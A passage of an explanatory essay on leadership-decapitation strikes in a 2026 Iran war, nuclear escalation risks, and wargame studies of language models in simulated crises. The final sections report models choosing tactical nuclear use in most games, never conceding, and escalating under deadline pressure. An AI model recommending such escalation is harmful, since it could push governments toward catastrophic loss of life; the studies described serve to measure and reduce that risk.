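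*After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the new leaders had little faith in any agreement with Trump because Iran had twice been attacked during talks. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reports that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures thought the Guards might now dominate important decisions. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) adds that the dispute over the nuclear programme remained unresolved and that the war was draining American military stocks.

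Azizi (2026) reports in *Tehran Games* that, as of 5 December, the strait was closed and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Rezaei had set seven conditions for reopening the strait, including an end to the blockade. He had also threatened American bases in Europe and data centres in the Gulf if the war resumed.

By then, the campaign had failed to bring down the government. It is harder to say whether killing the leaders backfired, because that requires a comparison with the same war had Ali Khamenei survived. Five weeks of bombing and two attacks during negotiations could have strengthened the hardliners even if he had lived. Khamenei was not a moderate either, and his government had killed thousands of people while crushing protests in January. The reports of more militant successors make it plausible that the killings backfired, but they don't show how much of the change came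 from the killings and how much from the war.

### Why the government survived

Toprani and Prochnicki argue that killing a leader can bring down a government when power depends on the leader personally, senior figures are losing their commitment to the system, and there is no tested way to choose a successor. Military pressure and someone ready to take advantage of the disruption make collapse more likely.

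Their clearest example is Nazi Germany. Rival parts of the state got their authority from access to Hitler, and German resistance to the Allies collapsed soon after his suicide in April 1945. They add that killing him in 1940, after his victory over France, might have changed little, because Germany's elite was still committed to him.

Iran met none of the three conditions. Ali Khamenei acted more as an arbiter between centres of power than as the source of their authority. The Revolutionary Guards' own position depended on the system's survival, and the Assembly of Experts could appoint a successor.

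Iran had also prepared for attacks on its leaders. After the rapid fall of Saddam Hussein's centralised government in 2003, the Guards adopted a plan called "mosaic defence". In 2008 they reorganised into 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence and supplies and the authority to carry out certain operations without waiting for orders. Like the Islamic State's rules for choosing leaders, this made the Guards less dependent on any one person.

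Toprani and Prochnicki published their explanation in May 2026, when they already knew the government had survived, so it isn't a successful prediction. It also rests on a few chosen historical cases. But Iran's reorganisation took place 18 years before the attack, so anyone forecasting the response could have taken it into account.

### How a decapitation strike could lead to catastrophe

A worse outcome than Iran's is possible if the target is a nuclear-armed state. The argument for this danger has five parts:

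1. The strikes kill people who could negotiate or restrain others.
2. Authority passes to local commanders.
3. Some of those commanders have permission to launch nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital.
4. AI speeds up the strikes, leaving everyone less time to find out what is happening.
5. Opposing governments rely on similar AI models, which make similar mistakes.

Some evidence, including the reports from Iran, suggests that strikes remove people who could restrain others. Hakimullah Mehsud, the Pakistani Taliban leader, was reportedly ready for talks when a drone killed him. But Iran did not lose everyone willing to negotiate. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, took part in preliminary talks with the United States after Khamenei's death, and in August President Masoud Pezeshkian was still calling for a negotiated solution.

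The evidence on local commanders is mixed. Iran's provincial commands show that a state may give commanders authority in advance because it fears losing its leaders. But this doesn't show that the commanders ignored the capital after Khamenei's death or escalated the war on their own. By December, Azizi was describing a supreme leader who was consolidating power.

Some states also delegate nuclear decisions, at least on paper. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such arrangements may deter an enemy from trying to win a war by killing the leadership, but they also mean that more people could make a fatal mistake.

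Suppose ten commanders can each launch independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding in a crisis that the capital has been destroyed. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent

If the commanders instead work in five pairs and both members of a pair must agree, the chance falls to about 0.05 per cent. Pairing protects much less if both members rely on the same faulty warning.

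This danger could grow even if no one carries out a decapitation strike. If governments see that AI makes leaders easier to find and kill, some may authorize more commanders to launch nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state has done this in response to the Iran campaign.

No enemy state has killed the leaders of a nuclear-armed country, so the consequences are untested. Assassins killed John F. Kennedy in 1963 and Yitzhak Rabin, the prime minister of Israel, in 1995, and no nuclear launch followed. But neither killing was part of a foreign attack that cut military commanders off from their government, so these cases are limited evidence that such an attack wouldn't lead to a launch.

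AI seems to be speeding up strikes, judging by Maven's 1,000 targets in a day. There is no public evidence that this speed pushed the Iran war out of control, and the two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April, less than six weeks after the first attack.

Reliance on similar models is the most speculative part of the argument. Suppose two opposing governments each have an AI adviser that gives a dangerously wrong recommendation in 5 per cent of crises. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of crises. If the governments use the same model and it always makes the same errors for both, both advisers are wrong in 5 per cent of crises, 20 times as often. But no public evidence shows that opposing governments have relied on the same model in a nuclear crisis.

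Even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the decision to attack. Suppose a decapitation strike on a nuclear-armed state has a 50 per cent chance of leaving nobody able to negotiate a quick end to the fighting. If that happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that commanders lose contact with the capital, and if they do, a 5 per cent chance that one of them launches. The chance of a launch by this route is

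0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent

If the chance of a launch were 0.5 per cent, and the launch and any retaliation killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths. These numbers are invented, nobody has the data to estimate the real ones well, and the real risk may be lower. But even a small risk could mean many expected deaths, so a planner can't dismiss it just because each part of the argument is uncertain.

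### Language models in simulated crises

Governments could also ask AI models what to do in a nuclear crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence those decisions by drafting the options or summarising the intelligence.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could bluff.

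At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it deliberately only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule meant to represent accidents turned it into all-out war. These two cases show how an accident can be more dangerous when a side has already escalated.

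GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced defeat by a fixed turn. This fits the worry that less time leads to more dangerous decisions. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios.

A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five actions. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

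The two studies set very different tasks. Payne's models played long games that one side had to win, and some of their instructions warned that an opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond to it. The gap between 95 per cent of games and under 2 per cent of answers arises partly because the first figure counts whole games, and a game with many turns offers many chances to use a weapon. Neither figure measures how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

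Both studies also lack a human comparison, so they can't show whether AI was more aggressive than people would have been. Payne's models played only against models, and Jensen and colleagues had no experts answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format also left out sensible options such as asking for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

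Users may also be able to make models more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple changes users could make, and both showed promise in reducing escalation in a 14-day wargame. The researchers used one small model without safety training because they expected it to escalate often. The result may not hold for stronger models, but it suggests that escalation depends partly on how people set up the system.

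These experiments also give a first indication of what might happen if both sides used the same model. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so the results show only that using the same model on both sides doesn't always lead to the same outcome.

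Even copies of the same model may make different mistakes. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear action in others. Two governments are therefore less likely to receive the same bad advice at the same moment, but a government could also get a different recommendation just by asking again.

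All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in December 2026. A newer model may be more restrained or better at forecasting, but neither study measured how well models predict what a state will do after losing its leaders. Researchers could test this by giving a model only information from before 28 February 2026 and asking it who would be governing Iran that December.
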